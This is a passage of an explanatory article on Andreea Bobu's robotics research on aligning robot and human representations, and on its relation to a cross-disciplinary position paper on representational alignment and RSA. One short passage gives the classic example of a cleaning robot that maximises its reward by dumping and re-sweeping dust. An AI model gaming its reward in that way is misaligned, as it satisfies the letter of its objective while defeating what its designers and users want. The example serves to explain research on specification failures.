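# Andreea Bobu and representational alignment: the robotics definition and the wider research programme

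## Representations, and why two research communities compare them

A representation is the internal description of the world that a person, brain or machine uses to judge, decide or act. Representational alignment is the extent to which two systems, such as people, brains, robots or computer models, have similar representations. Every representation keeps some aspects of a situation and drops the rest, so two systems can face the same scene and work from different versions of it. Roboticists care about this because a robot that works from the wrong version will serve people badly. Psychologists and neuroscientists, who took up the subject earlier, want to know whether two people, or a person and a monkey, see the world alike, but they cannot observe their representations directly.

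On the robotics side, much of the work comes from Andreea Bobu, who completed her PhD under Anca Dragan at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Her thesis, *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (2023), argues that robots should work out with each person what matters in a task, instead of relying only on stored data about how people behave. Bobu then spent a year as a research scientist at the AI Institute. Since 2024 she has been an assistant professor in MIT's Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics. She is also a member of CSAIL, MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and heads the Collaborative Learning and Autonomy Research (CLEAR) Lab. In an MIT talk, *Aligning Robot and Human Representations*, she illustrates the problem with a robot that moved a cup to within inches of her face. The motion was free of collisions, but the robot's planner checked for nothing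 else and had no measure of personal space.

### The mug and the laptop

Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a desk, past an open laptop. The person at the desk cares about two things, the mug's angle and its distance from the laptop, and these make up the person's representation of the task. The person also sees the mug's colour and the grain of the wood, but neither affects whether the robot does the job well.

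The robot starts from joint angles, camera images and the positions of objects. Its designer usually boils these down to a short list of features. A feature is one measurable aspect of a task, such as the tilt of the mug in degrees or its distance from the laptop in centimetres. On top of the features sits a reward function, a rule that scores situations by how well they meet what the person wants. The simplest kind gives each feature a weight and adds up the results:

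$$\text{reward} = w_1 \times \text{uprightness} + w_2 \times \text{distance from laptop}$$

The robot adds up this score over every moment of each possible motion and picks the motion with the highest total. The weights represent the person's preferences, so $w_2$ is large for someone with an expensive laptop and no backup.

Few people could write down their own weights, so the robot has to infer them. Reward learning means inferring a person's reward function from demonstrations (the person guides the arm through the task), corrections (the person pushes the arm while it moves) or comparisons (the person picks the better of two motions). This requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their actions. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) makes the usual one, that people choose well but not perfectly. Under this assumption,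 the probability of a motion is proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{reward}}$. When $\beta$ is zero the person acts at random, and as it grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best motion. The robot looks for the weights that make the person's actual behaviour most probable.

All of this works only if the list of features contains what the person cares about. Suppose the designer gave the robot uprightness and height above the table, and never thought of laptops. The mug drifts towards the keyboard and the person shoves the arm sideways. Nobody pushes a heavy arm in a perfectly straight line, so the mug also sinks by three centimetres. A standard learning rule compares the corrected motion with the planned one and shifts the weights towards whatever changed:

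$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \alpha \times (\text{features after the push} - \text{features before it})$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. The robot's features capture the drop in height but not the sideways movement, so the weight on height falls and the robot carries the next mug lower but just as close to the laptop. More shoves of the same kind only strengthen the mistake, because the robot has no weight for laptop distance to adjust.

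Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the same failure with a different missing feature. A person pushes the arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, so it detects a change in its distance to the table and learns to move closer to the table. To see how often ordinary pushes mislead a robot in this way, the researchers asked 12 people to correct an arm carrying a cup. Each person tried to change the cup's orientation, its distance from the table or its distance from the person. The arm did not learn while the pushes were recorded. Afterwards the researchers ran the calculations with different features removed from the robot's list. Even without the feature the person meant to correct, the push produced sizeable changes in the remaining features, and a robot that trusts every correction would have learned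 from them.

The same recordings suggest how a robot could notice that a push is aimed at a feature missing from its list. Someone who wants a mug lower pushes it straight down, so a sideways push probably has another purpose. Bobu and colleagues measured how efficiently a push achieves the changes the robot can detect. Pushes aimed at a feature on the robot's list scored significantly higher than pushes aimed at a missing one (p = 0.0017). The measure is not foolproof. In a later paper, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues concede that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the features it has and attribute the rest to human clumsiness. This will happen more often as the robot's model gets richer.

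Bobu and colleagues argue that giving the robot a longer list would not be enough, because no designer can name in advance everything that might matter in a real home. A neural network that learns rewards straight from raw measurements needs no list, but it does need a great deal of varied data, since a single demonstration fits too many explanations. A person who steers a cup around a laptop may want to protect the laptop, keep the cup upright, or simply move in a curve. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) generalise from such difficulties. They argue that people give demonstrations and corrections based on their own representation while the robot interprets them using its own, so the robot may learn the wrong reward function where the two differ. They also think it unreasonable to expect the two representations to match by luck.

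### Comparing minds from the outside

A roboticist can print out a robot's list of features but not a person's. The worry that two people might look at the same colour and have different experiences goes back to John Locke, as Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) note in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, a survey and position paper spanning cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning. Cognitive scientists typically get around this problem by treating people as black boxes and inferring their representations from their behaviour.

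People can judge similarity fairly reliably. A researcher can show someone two objects and ask how alike they are, or show three and ask which is least like the other two (an odd-one-out judgment). People can say that a mug is more like a glass than like a laptop without knowing how their own minds represent these objects. With enough such answers, the researcher can fill in a table of distances between objects. Multidimensional scaling, a technique that the psychologist Roger Shepard helped develop in the 1960s, turns the table into a map on which similar things lie close together.

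Tables of this kind also allow a comparison between people that Locke's puzzle seemed to rule out. We can check whether red is closer to orange than to green for two people, even though we can't check whether they see the same red. In 1970 Shepard and Susan Chipman called this idea second-order isomorphism, meaning a match between two sets of relations that does not require the related things themselves to match one by one.

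Neuroscientists face a version of the same obstacle. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes the activity of a brain region as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. Pictures of a mug and a laptop produce different points. Two brains have different neurons, and different numbers of them, so a point in one brain's space has no corresponding position in the other's. However, the distances between points can be compared across brains. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) built a general method on this comparison, meant to connect brain recordings, behaviour and computer models. The method, known as RSA, has three steps.

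1. Present the same stimuli to both systems and record each system's response to every stimulus. The response may be the firing of neurons, a brain scan or the activity inside a computer model.
2. For each system separately, measure how far apart its responses to every pair of stimuli lie, and put the distances in a table. A common measure is 1 minus the correlation between the two responses, which gives 0 when the two patterns rise and fall together.
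3. Correlate the two tables. If pairs that lie far apart in one system also lie far apart in the other, the correlation is high.

A simplified version of the mug example has four scenes, with the mug upright or tilted and near the laptop or far from it. For each system, the distance between two scenes is the number of aspects in which it registers a difference. The person registers both the mug's tilt and its proximity to the laptop, while the robot registers only the tilt.

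| Pair of scenes | Person's distance | Robot's distance |
|---|---|---|
| upright, far / upright, near | 1 | 0 |
| upright, far / tilted, far | 1 | 1 |
| upright, far / tilted, near | 2 | 1 |
| upright, near / tilted, far | 2 | 1 |
| upright, near / tilted, near | 1 | 1 |
| tilted, far / tilted, near | 1 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.5, but only the zeros show what is wrong with the robot. They fall on exactly the pairs that differ only in how near the mug is to the laptop.

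The best-known use of the method compared species. *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues, 2008) used 92 pictures of faces, bodies, natural objects and artefacts to study inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system that deals with whole objects. The monkey data came from electrode recordings of 674 neurons in two animals. Four people viewed the same pictures in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen, a slow and indirect trace of neural activity, in blocks of tissue about two millimetres across. The two kinds of data could not be matched neuron by neuron, but each species' data gave a distance for each of the 4,186 pairs of pictures, and these distances could be compared.

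The tables correlated at r = 0.49. Shuffling the picture labels 10,000 times almost never produced a match that close (p < 0.0001). In both species, the pictures divided into animate and inanimate groups, with faces and bodies forming clusters within the animate group. The researchers had not put these categories into the analysis. Visual resemblance alone does not explain the grouping, since simple models based on colour, outline and the early stages of vision did not reproduce it.

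A correlation of 0.49 leaves about three quarters of the variation in one table unaccounted for by the other. Some of that is probably noise, because the scanning time was divided among 92 pictures, leaving little for each. Some of it may be a real difference between the species. The correlation was 0.51 among animate things, 0.20 among inanimate things and −0.05 among human faces alone, though the last result is weak evidence because there were only 12 human faces. But the activity patterns for different human faces did differ more in human brains than in monkey brains, as one would expect if each species is better at telling its own members apart.

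Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013), in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, compared distance tables from brains and from judgments, and found that objects which evoke similar activity in human inferior temporal cortex also tend to strike people as similar. Kriegeskorte and Kievit point out that people's judgments separate human from non-human and man-made from natural more strongly than this brain region does. Judgments also depend on what the researcher asks, since a mug and a laptop look nothing alike but are often found on the same desk. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, a more recent study that compares judgments with brain activity over time, therefore uses separate tables for looks, meaning and the settings in which objects occur.

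The position paper by Muttenthaler and colleagues brings the two lines of work together, and its 33 authors include both Kriegeskorte and Bobu. It defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree, and it counts the monkey study and Bobu's robots as examples. In her own robotics papers, Bobu asks for something more specific, a small robot representation from which the human's can easily be recovered. Both communities speak of aligned representations, but they may not mean the same thing.

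## Bobu's definition and experiments in robot learning

In imitation learning, a simpler alternative to reward learning, the robot copies the actions a person takes in each situation. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues point out that both approaches assume, without stating it, that the robot's representation already contains whatever the person was paying attention to, in a form the robot can easily use. They think nobody should rely on this assumption in the real world, but they reviewed more than 100 robotics papers and found little work that tackled it directly.

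A standard example is a cleaning robot whose reward is the amount of dust it picks up. It can maximise this reward by repeatedly dumping the dust and sweeping it up again, because the designer's representation includes the dust collected but not the dust added to the floor. According to AIhub's *Generations in Dialogue* page, Bobu discussed this gap between what designers think they programmed and what they actually programmed in a podcast interview for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI).

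### Four requirements and a formula

Bobu and colleagues set four requirements for a robot's representation. It should capture every aspect of the task that matters to the person, and it should leave out everything else, because a robot that tracks irrelevant details may learn from coincidences. For example, if a laptop always stood on the left during training, the robot may learn to avoid the left side instead of the laptop. Learning the representation should take little of the person's time and effort, and people should be able to inspect and understand it.

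They turn these requirements into a score for how well a robot's representation $\phi_R$ aligns with a person's representation $\phi_H$:

$$\psi(\phi_R, \phi_H) = -\min_F \sum_{s} \lVert F^\top \phi_R(o_R) - \phi_H(o_H) \rVert^2 \; - \; \lambda \cdot \dim(\Phi_R)$$

For each situation $s$, the person observes $o_H$ and the robot observes $o_R$. Each one's representation turns those observations into a list of numbers. The matrix $F$ converts the robot's list into an estimate of the person's, in which every number is a weighted sum of the robot's numbers. The recovery error is the sum, over all situations, of the squared differences between the estimate and the person's actual list, using the $F$ that makes this sum smallest. The last term multiplies the length of the robot's list by a penalty $\lambda$, which the designer sets. Both terms have a minus sign, so better scores are closer to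 zero.

In a small example with the mug and the laptop, an upright mug counts as +1 and a tilted one as −1, while being far from the laptop counts as +1 and being near it as −1. The person then represents each of the four possible scenes as a pair of numbers. With $\lambda$ set to 0.1, four robots score as follows.

| What the robot represents | Recovery error | Numbers in the list | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
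| tilt and laptop distance | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| tilt, laptop distance and eight irrelevant measurements | 0 | 10 | −1.0 |
| tilt only | 4 | 1 | −4.1 |
| a single code, 2 × tilt + laptop distance | 4 | 1 | −4.1 |

The robot in the bottom row encodes the four scenes as 3, 1, −1 and −3, so it can tell them all apart. It still scores as badly as the robot that ignores the laptop, because rescaling its one number cannot produce both of the person's numbers.

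This follows from requiring a linear map. If $F$ could be any function, neither the single code nor a sufficiently detailed camera image would have any recovery error. But the robot would have to learn $F$ from examples labelled by the person, and complicated functions need many labels. Requiring a linear map therefore builds the need for low human effort into the score. Bobu and colleagues cite experimental work suggesting that linear maps are a good stand-in for simple ones in general. The score has no separate term for explainability, which they argue takes little extra work, since a robot that can translate its representation into the person's can show the person translated examples.

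Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their formula defines a goal without providing a practical way to reach it. Calculating the score requires the person's representation of every situation, and finding the best robot representation would mean searching an impossibly large space of functions. They defend the formula as a common standard for comparing approximate methods and as a way to connect their work to other fields, such as research on data compression. The score also depends on $\lambda$. They set $\lambda$ to 0.0001 when they rescored some of their earlier experiments, so a list of 27 numbers loses only 0.0027 points.

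None of the four types of representation in their survey meets all the requirements, and better structure improves alignment but takes more human effort. The identity representation uses the robot's raw observations directly. It keeps all the robot's information, but it is huge and hard to interpret, and learning from it can take thousands of demonstrations per task. A feature set is short and readable and lets a robot learn from little data, provided somebody thought of the right features. A feature embedding is a short list of numbers that a neural network learns all at once. The network can learn it with little human effort from exercises such as reconstructing its own camera image, but then nothing ensures that the numbers reflect what people care about. Human labels would make that connection, but they take work to provide. Graphs of objects, subtasks or causes are easy to read but laborious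 to build.

### Teaching one feature at a time

In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu and colleagues had people put that effort into individual features. To teach a feature, the person gives a feature trace. This means placing the arm where the feature is strongest, for example directly above the laptop, and guiding it to where the feature has faded away. Nobody has to supply numbers. The robot assumes only that the feature weakens along the way, so any two moments on the trace form a comparison in which the earlier one ranks higher. A trace of 31 recorded positions, the average length in the experiments, yields 465 comparisons. A neural network $\phi$ then learns to reproduce them under the rule

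$$P(s \text{ ranks above } s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

A second part of the training pushes the starts of all traces towards one shared high value and their ends towards one shared low value.

Someone familiar with the method first taught six features to a real seven-joint arm. Four traces were enough for height above the table or distance from the laptop, while a feature describing the space between two objects needed more. Twelve people new to the method then taught three features, using ten traces for each. All had technical backgrounds and 11 were men. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features had much lower error than an untrained network (p < 0.0001) and did not differ significantly from features the researchers had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.0964), though a study of 12 people could easily miss a moderate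 difference.

The researchers also tested whether such features help a robot learn a whole reward function from scratch. They wrote a correct reward that depended on one, two or three features, then compared two learners. One received up to ten traces per feature, plus one, two or three demonstrations of how to combine the features. The other was a neural network that learned the reward directly from 27 raw measurements, with up to 10, 20 or 30 demonstrations. The learner with features came closer to the correct reward overall (p < 0.0001), although the neural network did well on the single-feature task once it had enough data. In their 2024 paper, Bobu and colleagues summarise the result as an alignment error about a third of the identity representation's.

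When the features came from the 12 novices, errors in several features added up in the combined reward, and the result was no longer significantly better than the rival method's. The comparison favoured the rival method, which learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm, while the novices had struggled with a computer mouse. In an easier test, where the robot lacked only one feature, the novices' features still outperformed the rival method.

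The figure of "a third" refers to error in the learned reward, not in the recovered features. Bobu and colleagues treat the two as similar by regarding the reward weights as the linear map $F$. But a reward is a single weighted sum, so errors in two features can cancel out. The two learners were also taught in different ways, so the figure compares complete methods, not just their representations.

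### Learning from judgments of similarity

Teaching features one by one presupposes that people can say what the features are. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, tried a less direct route. A person watches three robot motions and picks the two that are most alike, much as psychologists ask people to find the odd one out among three objects. A neural network turns each motion into a short list of numbers and learns to place the chosen pair close together and the third motion further away. For a motion $A$, its match $P$ and the odd one out $N$, the training penalty is

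$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

where $d$ is the squared distance between two lists. The penalty reaches zero once the odd motion is further away than the match by at least the margin $\alpha$. The researchers hoped that these judgments would not depend on what a person happens to want. Someone may want a full mug kept away from the laptop and an empty one kept near it, but distance from the laptop matters in both cases.

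Their main test closely resembles the recovery error in the later formula. They froze the learned representation, fitted a linear map from it to the true features, and measured the squared error. In simulation, with four true features and computer-generated answers, the method beat all four alternatives once it had enough answers. For the robot arm, 100 answers were too few to help it learn rewards, but 1,000 were plenty. One alternative, an untrained network with random weights, often did better than networks trained on people's preferences between motions, which suggests that learning a representation biased in the wrong direction can be worse than learning none.

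Ten people then each answered 100 similarity questions about a simulated arm, with only two features to consider: height above the table and distance from the laptop. A representation trained on their pooled answers predicted those features twice as well as the untrained network (p < 0.0001). Rewards built on it also predicted participants' choices between motions better (p = 0.0246). The benefit held when the researchers tested each person on a representation trained only on the other nine people's answers (p = 0.0427), so one group's answers may also work for new people. The effect was much smaller than in simulation, though. Some participants judged the same motions differently from different camera angles. Others struggled to trade off the two features, and Bobu and colleagues concede that similarity judgments may not be independent of preferences after all.

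The 2024 paper rescored the simulation data with its formula and again found that embeddings trained on enough human answers beat both unsupervised embeddings and the identity representation (the raw observations). The comparison with raw observations is hard to trace to the original study, which did not list them among its alternatives.

Each of these scores compares the robot's representation with a human one, which the researchers supplied every time. In the feature-learning study, they told people which features to teach. In the similarity study, they explained the two features before asking any questions, and later used a story to assign each participant a preference, such as smoke in the kitchen that the robot should stay above. Bobu and colleagues write that they "almost 'engineered'" their participants' internal representation. The experiments therefore show that a robot can recover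 a known target from noisy human input. We don't know whether that target resembles what people have in mind without a briefing, or whether two people in the same setting would share it. The studies also don't test whether a robot can discover a feature that no researcher thought of, although missing features were the reason for this research.

### Using language to say what matters

Bobu's recent work relies more on words. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, pair each demonstration with an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". (IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, the technical name for inferring a reward from behaviour.) A large language model reads the instruction, along with a description of the 19 numbers that make up the robot's state, and marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. During training, the method adds random noise to the irrelevant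 numbers one at a time and penalises any change in the reward:

$$\sum_{j} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\, r(s^{(j)}) - r(s) \,\big|$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if number $j$ is relevant and 0 if it isn't, and $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with noise added to number $j$. Deleting the irrelevant numbers would be simpler, but then a single wrong mark would remove information the robot needs. In the experiments, deletion did poorly with the language model's imperfect marks.

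People also give vague instructions, such as "Stay away" without saying from what. In these cases, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person was avoiding. Its suggestions included the correct interpretation 76.4% of the time.

The simulated people had 242 possible preferences, built from five features that each person could favour, avoid or ignore. *Masked IRL* outperformed an earlier method that also used language by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. For a test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The gap between the motions chosen using the learned reward and the best available motions was 44.8% smaller than with the earlier method. The language model tended to mark too many numbers as relevant. Given clear instructions, it missed nothing relevant, but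 about a fifth of the numbers it marked were irrelevant.

Oddly, learning to ignore irrelevant numbers would not improve the robot's score under the 2024 formula, because the formula counts the length of the list and the network still takes in all 19 numbers.

*QuickLAP* (2025) combines language with physical pushes to estimate reward weights. In one manipulation task, the error in the estimates was 0.10 with pushes alone and 0.04 with both. Using only language in the final calculation did just as well, though the language model had read a description of the push.

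A complete list of features does not rule out misunderstanding. Bobu names misalignment caused by different ways of modelling people as a research aim of its own. One common modelling choice is to assume that a person takes equal care over every feature, which the single number $\beta$ in the standard model implies. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, drop that assumption and give each feature its own $\beta_i$:

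$$P(\text{motion}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i \, w_i \, \phi_i(\text{motion})\Big)$$

Suppose a person concentrates so hard on keeping a cup upright that its distance from the laptop varies at random. Then $\beta_i$ for laptop distance is close to zero, and the demonstrations fit any weight $w_i$ equally well. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was busy with the cup. But it can detect that the distance varied unusually widely, tell the person it is uncertain about the laptop, and ask for more demonstrations.

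Twelve people tried this with a real arm. When the robot named the uncertain feature, their new demonstrations raised the learned reward's performance by 0.021 on a normalised scale. Performance fell by 0.018 when the robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when it first showed what it had learned so far. The differences are small but statistically significant (p < 0.001). When the robot named a feature, the learning rule also gave that feature extra weight. Merker and colleagues told participants all four objectives beforehand and had the robot always name the right feature, so the study tested whether a good question helps people teach. They tested the robot's ability to find the right question only in simulation.

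In October 2026 Bobu's lab extended this work by letting people edit the feature list in plain language. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) cites both Bobu's 2024 definition and the position paper when it introduces representation misalignment. If a person types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for the laptop, widen it to all electronics, and remove an irrelevant feature about a bowl. In seven simulated navigation tests, the system scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 (worst possible behaviour) to 1 (best). An earlier method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. Twelve participants also rated the new system better than the earlier method at understanding their intent (p = 0.006).

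As before, the researchers had fixed the correct preference in advance, and participants typed corrections to steer the robot towards it. The lab also acknowledges that a language model's common sense works for widely held preferences but fails for personal or counterintuitive ones. That is a serious limitation for research that aims to fit robots to individuals, because the least help would go to people with unusual preferences, such as someone who likes an espresso right beside the laptop to keep the rest of the desk clear.

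## The position paper and the place of robotics in it

In October 2023, Muttenthaler and colleagues posted the first version of the position paper that Bobu's lab now cites alongside her own definition. Its 30 authors, including Bobu, called it a working paper and asked readers to suggest changes. The November 2024 revision added three authors, including Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who had helped to create RSA. Muttenthaler and colleagues published the final version, which runs to 81 pages, in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2025.

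In 2023 the authors wrote that every study of representational alignment has the same five components, but in later versions they weakened this to most studies.

They still argue that cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers know too little of one another's work, and so rediscover the same ideas under different names and repeat the same mistakes. Muttenthaler and colleagues compare the situation to the Tower of Babel. One of their examples is cross-model alignment, a machine-learning technique that translates an image model's internal representations into those of a text model. It is essentially linear regression, which neuroscientists also use to map one set of representations onto another. Bobu's recovery error could be another example, since it also comes from a linear regression.

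### Five components

To give the fields a common language, Muttenthaler and colleagues describe a study by five choices researchers can make: the data, the two systems, the measurements of each system, the embeddings and the alignment function. An embedding is the measurements converted into a form that can be compared, and the alignment function turns two embeddings into one score.

The middle column of the table below follows their description of the study of monkeys and people. The right-hand column applies the same headings to Bobu's study of similarity judgments, which they do not discuss.

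| Component | Monkeys and people | Bobu's similarity study |
|---|---|---|
| Data | pictures of objects | sets of three robot motions |
| Systems | monkeys and people | people and a neural network |
| Measurements | electrode recordings and brain scans | people's choices of the two most similar motions, and the network's list of numbers for each motion |
| Embeddings | a table of distances for each species | none, since the choices and lists serve as they are |
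| Alignment function | correlation between the two tables | a penalty that falls as the network moves similar motions together and the odd one out away |

The framework keeps a system's representation separate from the researcher's measurement of it. Nobody can record every neuron in a monkey's brain, so a low score may reflect poor recordings and not a real difference. With a neural network, researchers can in principle read out the entire internal state. In symbols, for stimuli $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and systems $f$ and $g$, the whole procedure is

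$$V = \varphi\big(\mu(f(s_1), \dots, f(s_n))\big), \qquad W = \chi\big(\nu(g(s_1), \dots, g(s_n))\big), \qquad \text{score} = \delta(V, W)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the measurements, $\varphi$ and $\chi$ produce the embeddings, and $\delta$ is the alignment function. The framework requires only that $\delta$ produce a single number expressing similarity or dissimilarity. It need not be symmetric, because a symmetric score can obscure which system contains more information.

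The choice of function can determine the result. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine two systems that encode the same two signals. One devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and the other does the reverse. The systems are identical when compared by linear regression but very dissimilar when compared by RSA.

The same thing can happen with the mug and the laptop. Suppose one robot has 99 sensors for the mug's tilt and one for whether the laptop is near, while a second robot has one sensor for tilt and 99 for the laptop. A linear map converts either robot's readings into the other's without error. But if the distance between two scenes is the number of sensors whose readings differ, the robots' distance tables correlate at −0.48. Either robot could give a person the same information, so the regression is more useful here. A neuroscientist who wants to know what most of a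 brain region is doing might prefer RSA. The authors recommend trying several measures and checking whether they support the same conclusion.

### Measuring, bridging and increasing

Muttenthaler and colleagues also sort studies by their objective. Some researchers only want to measure how similar two systems already are. Nori Jacoby and Josh McDermott did this in 2017 for the sense of rhythm, comparing people in the United States with the Tsimané of the Bolivian Amazon. Participants heard a random rhythm and tapped it back. The average of their taps became the next rhythm to copy, and after about five rounds the rhythms drifted towards the patterns that people expect. The researchers could then compare where each group's rhythms clustered. A later study of 39 groups in 15 countries found clusters near simple whole-number ratios everywhere, though their relative importance varied widely from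 place to place.

Bridging means bringing two representations into a shared space. Brains differ in shape, so lining up people's scans by anatomy loses information. In 2018 Thomas O'Connell and Marvin Chun instead fitted a linear transformation from each person's brain scans to the internal activity of an image-recognition network. This let them average the transformed scans across people and use the result to predict where people look in a picture.

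The remaining objective is to increase alignment by changing at least one of the systems. A separate 2023 study led by Lukas Muttenthaler used people's odd-one-out judgments about images of 1,854 kinds of object to learn a linear transformation of a vision model's representation. The transformation made the model's choices more like people's and also made the model better at learning from a few examples and spotting anomalies.

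Bobu's similarity study has the same objective as the vision research and uses nearly the same kind of judgment. The vision researchers could draw on 1.46 million human judgments, while Bobu's ten participants gave 1,000 in total. A robot that has to suit one household could hardly collect more than that.

Greater alignment with people does not always help a model learn faster. In *Why should we care if machines learn human-like representations?*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared how well 491 vision models learned from a single example. The models most and least aligned with people both did well, while those in between did worst. If the pattern holds when researchers alter a single model, partly improving a badly misaligned model's alignment could make it learn more slowly.

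### What the paper takes from Bobu's work

Bobu is listed as the fifth author, but her position doesn't indicate how much she contributed, because the list is alphabetical by first name apart from the two joint first authors and the four senior authors. Andreea Bobu therefore comes directly after Andi Peng, her co-author on the robotics definition. In the acknowledgements, the authors name their funders and thank colleagues for comments, but they don't say who wrote which part.

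The position paper's review of artificial intelligence research includes a short subsection on human-robot interaction, which cites three of Bobu's papers: the one that defines aligned representations, an early one on feature traces, and one on corrections that a robot's features cannot explain. The subsection's example is a coffee-making robot, which has to represent what the user cares about, such as the brand and flavour of the coffee, the cup's orientation and its distance from obstacles.

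Muttenthaler and colleagues then contrast two ways of giving a robot such a representation, much as Bobu's survey does. The first is to build in structure, such as a set of features, which is "useful only if correct". The second is to have a neural network learn directly from raw observations, which they call the identity representation, using Bobu's term. Such a network may pick up irrelevant details and coincidences. They suggest involving people in the alignment process instead of treating them as a fixed source of data, which is close to the central argument of Bobu's thesis.

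Bobu and Peng probably wrote this subsection, or at least supplied its content. They are the only people who co-wrote both the robotics definition and the position paper, and the subsection follows their argument closely. This is an inference, since another author could have written the same summary after reading their work.

The subsection covers Bobu's argument but leaves out her formula and her experimental results. Robotics hardly appears elsewhere in the paper. It describes nine studies in detail, three each from cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning, and none of them involves a robot. Its table of example studies has nearly 60 rows, most of them about responses to images, and no row compares a person with a robot. The closest entry is about software agents that learn to communicate with each other about images. All of this is true of both the 2024 revision and the published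 version.

The table is weak evidence that the authors see robotics as marginal. They describe it as illustrative rather than complete and ask readers to suggest additions. They also deliberately included papers from Re-Align, a workshop on representational alignment at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine-learning conference.

The framework itself does not exclude robots either. One row covers two studies that trained neural networks on human judgments about images, using a hinge loss, the same general kind of penalty as in Bobu's similarity study. Replacing "images" with "robot motions" in that row would have been enough to include her study.

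A working robot would be harder to fit into the framework because it changes its surroundings. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that most of their case studies involve systems that do not. They say the framework can be extended to systems that do by replacing the fixed set of stimuli with the states of the environment, but they treat the environment as stationary for simplicity.

This simplification matters for a robot arm because the arm's actions determine what it observes next. A robot with no feature for the laptop will carry the mug over the keyboard and so encounter scenes that a better robot would avoid. Its alignment score would depend on whether the researcher tested it on its own path, on a person's path or on a random sample of scenes. Bobu's formula adds up errors over situations, so a researcher using it has to make the same choice.

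### A joint experiment

The two groups have also worked together on robots. Sucholutsky, a joint first author of the position paper, and Thomas Griffiths, a senior author, had collaborated with Peng on language-guided abstraction, in which a language model uses an instruction to pick out the parts of a scene that matter and the robot learns only from those. Sucholutsky and Griffiths cite that work as one of four case studies on the benefits of human-like representations, and they count robots among the systems that form representations.

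Bobu joined the three of them for the sequel, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), which addresses preferences that people leave out of their instructions. Someone who says "throw away the can" may also want the robot to keep clear of electronics. The earlier method would treat a laptop on the floor as irrelevant to the instruction and remove it from the robot's view.

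The new method looks for pairs of demonstrations that differ in a way the instruction can't explain. For example, a person may guide the robot straight across a shirt on the floor but steer it around a drill. Let $\tau$ and $\tau'$ be the two motions, $s$ and $s'$ the scenes in which they begin, and $\ell$ the instruction. The function $f$ removes everything from a scene that the instruction does not make relevant. The method infers a hidden preference when

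$$\lVert \tau - \tau' \rVert^2 > \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad f(s, \ell) = f(s', \ell)$$

When the motions differ by more than a threshold $\kappa$ even though the scenes should be equivalent, GPT-4 suggests preferences that might explain the difference and gives each one a probability. If one preference is clearly the most probable, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it asks the person. GPT-4 then uses the preference to decide again which objects matter, and the robot learns to imitate the demonstrations from images in which everything else is blank.

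Peng and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm, using nine hidden preferences, such as avoiding hot objects. For each preference, the robot learned from 20 demonstrations and then faced situations with some objects it had not seen in training. The new method tended to succeed more often than the earlier method or learning from full images, but its advantage was statistically significant for only four of the nine preferences. With five test scenes per preference, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

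Twelve people then took part in a study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food. Each participant conveyed preferences in two ways, by describing them in their own words and by picking the relevant features from a list. Describing them took less effort and caused less frustration (p < 0.001 for both), and participants' ratings of the robot's performance did not differ significantly (p = 0.14). Simulated robots that asked for preferences succeeded more often than robots that used the earlier method without asking (p < 0.05).

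The researchers scored those robots against the features each participant had picked. This partly fixes a weakness of Bobu's other experiments, in which the researchers decided what the human representation was. Here, though, the researchers still wrote the list of features and gave participants background stories, such as having guests over for dinner.

The team also tried the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. After demonstrations in which a person steered it around a drill, Spot avoided a laptop, an object absent from its training. Most of its failures happened because the software that describes objects in words misdescribed them. Peng and colleagues write that the robot completed its tasks consistently, but they give no success rates.

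Throughout the study, the researchers judged the method by whether robots completed their tasks and by participants' opinions of it. They did not calculate an alignment score, even though four of the eight had co-authored a general framework for doing so months earlier.

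## Where the two uses of the term differ

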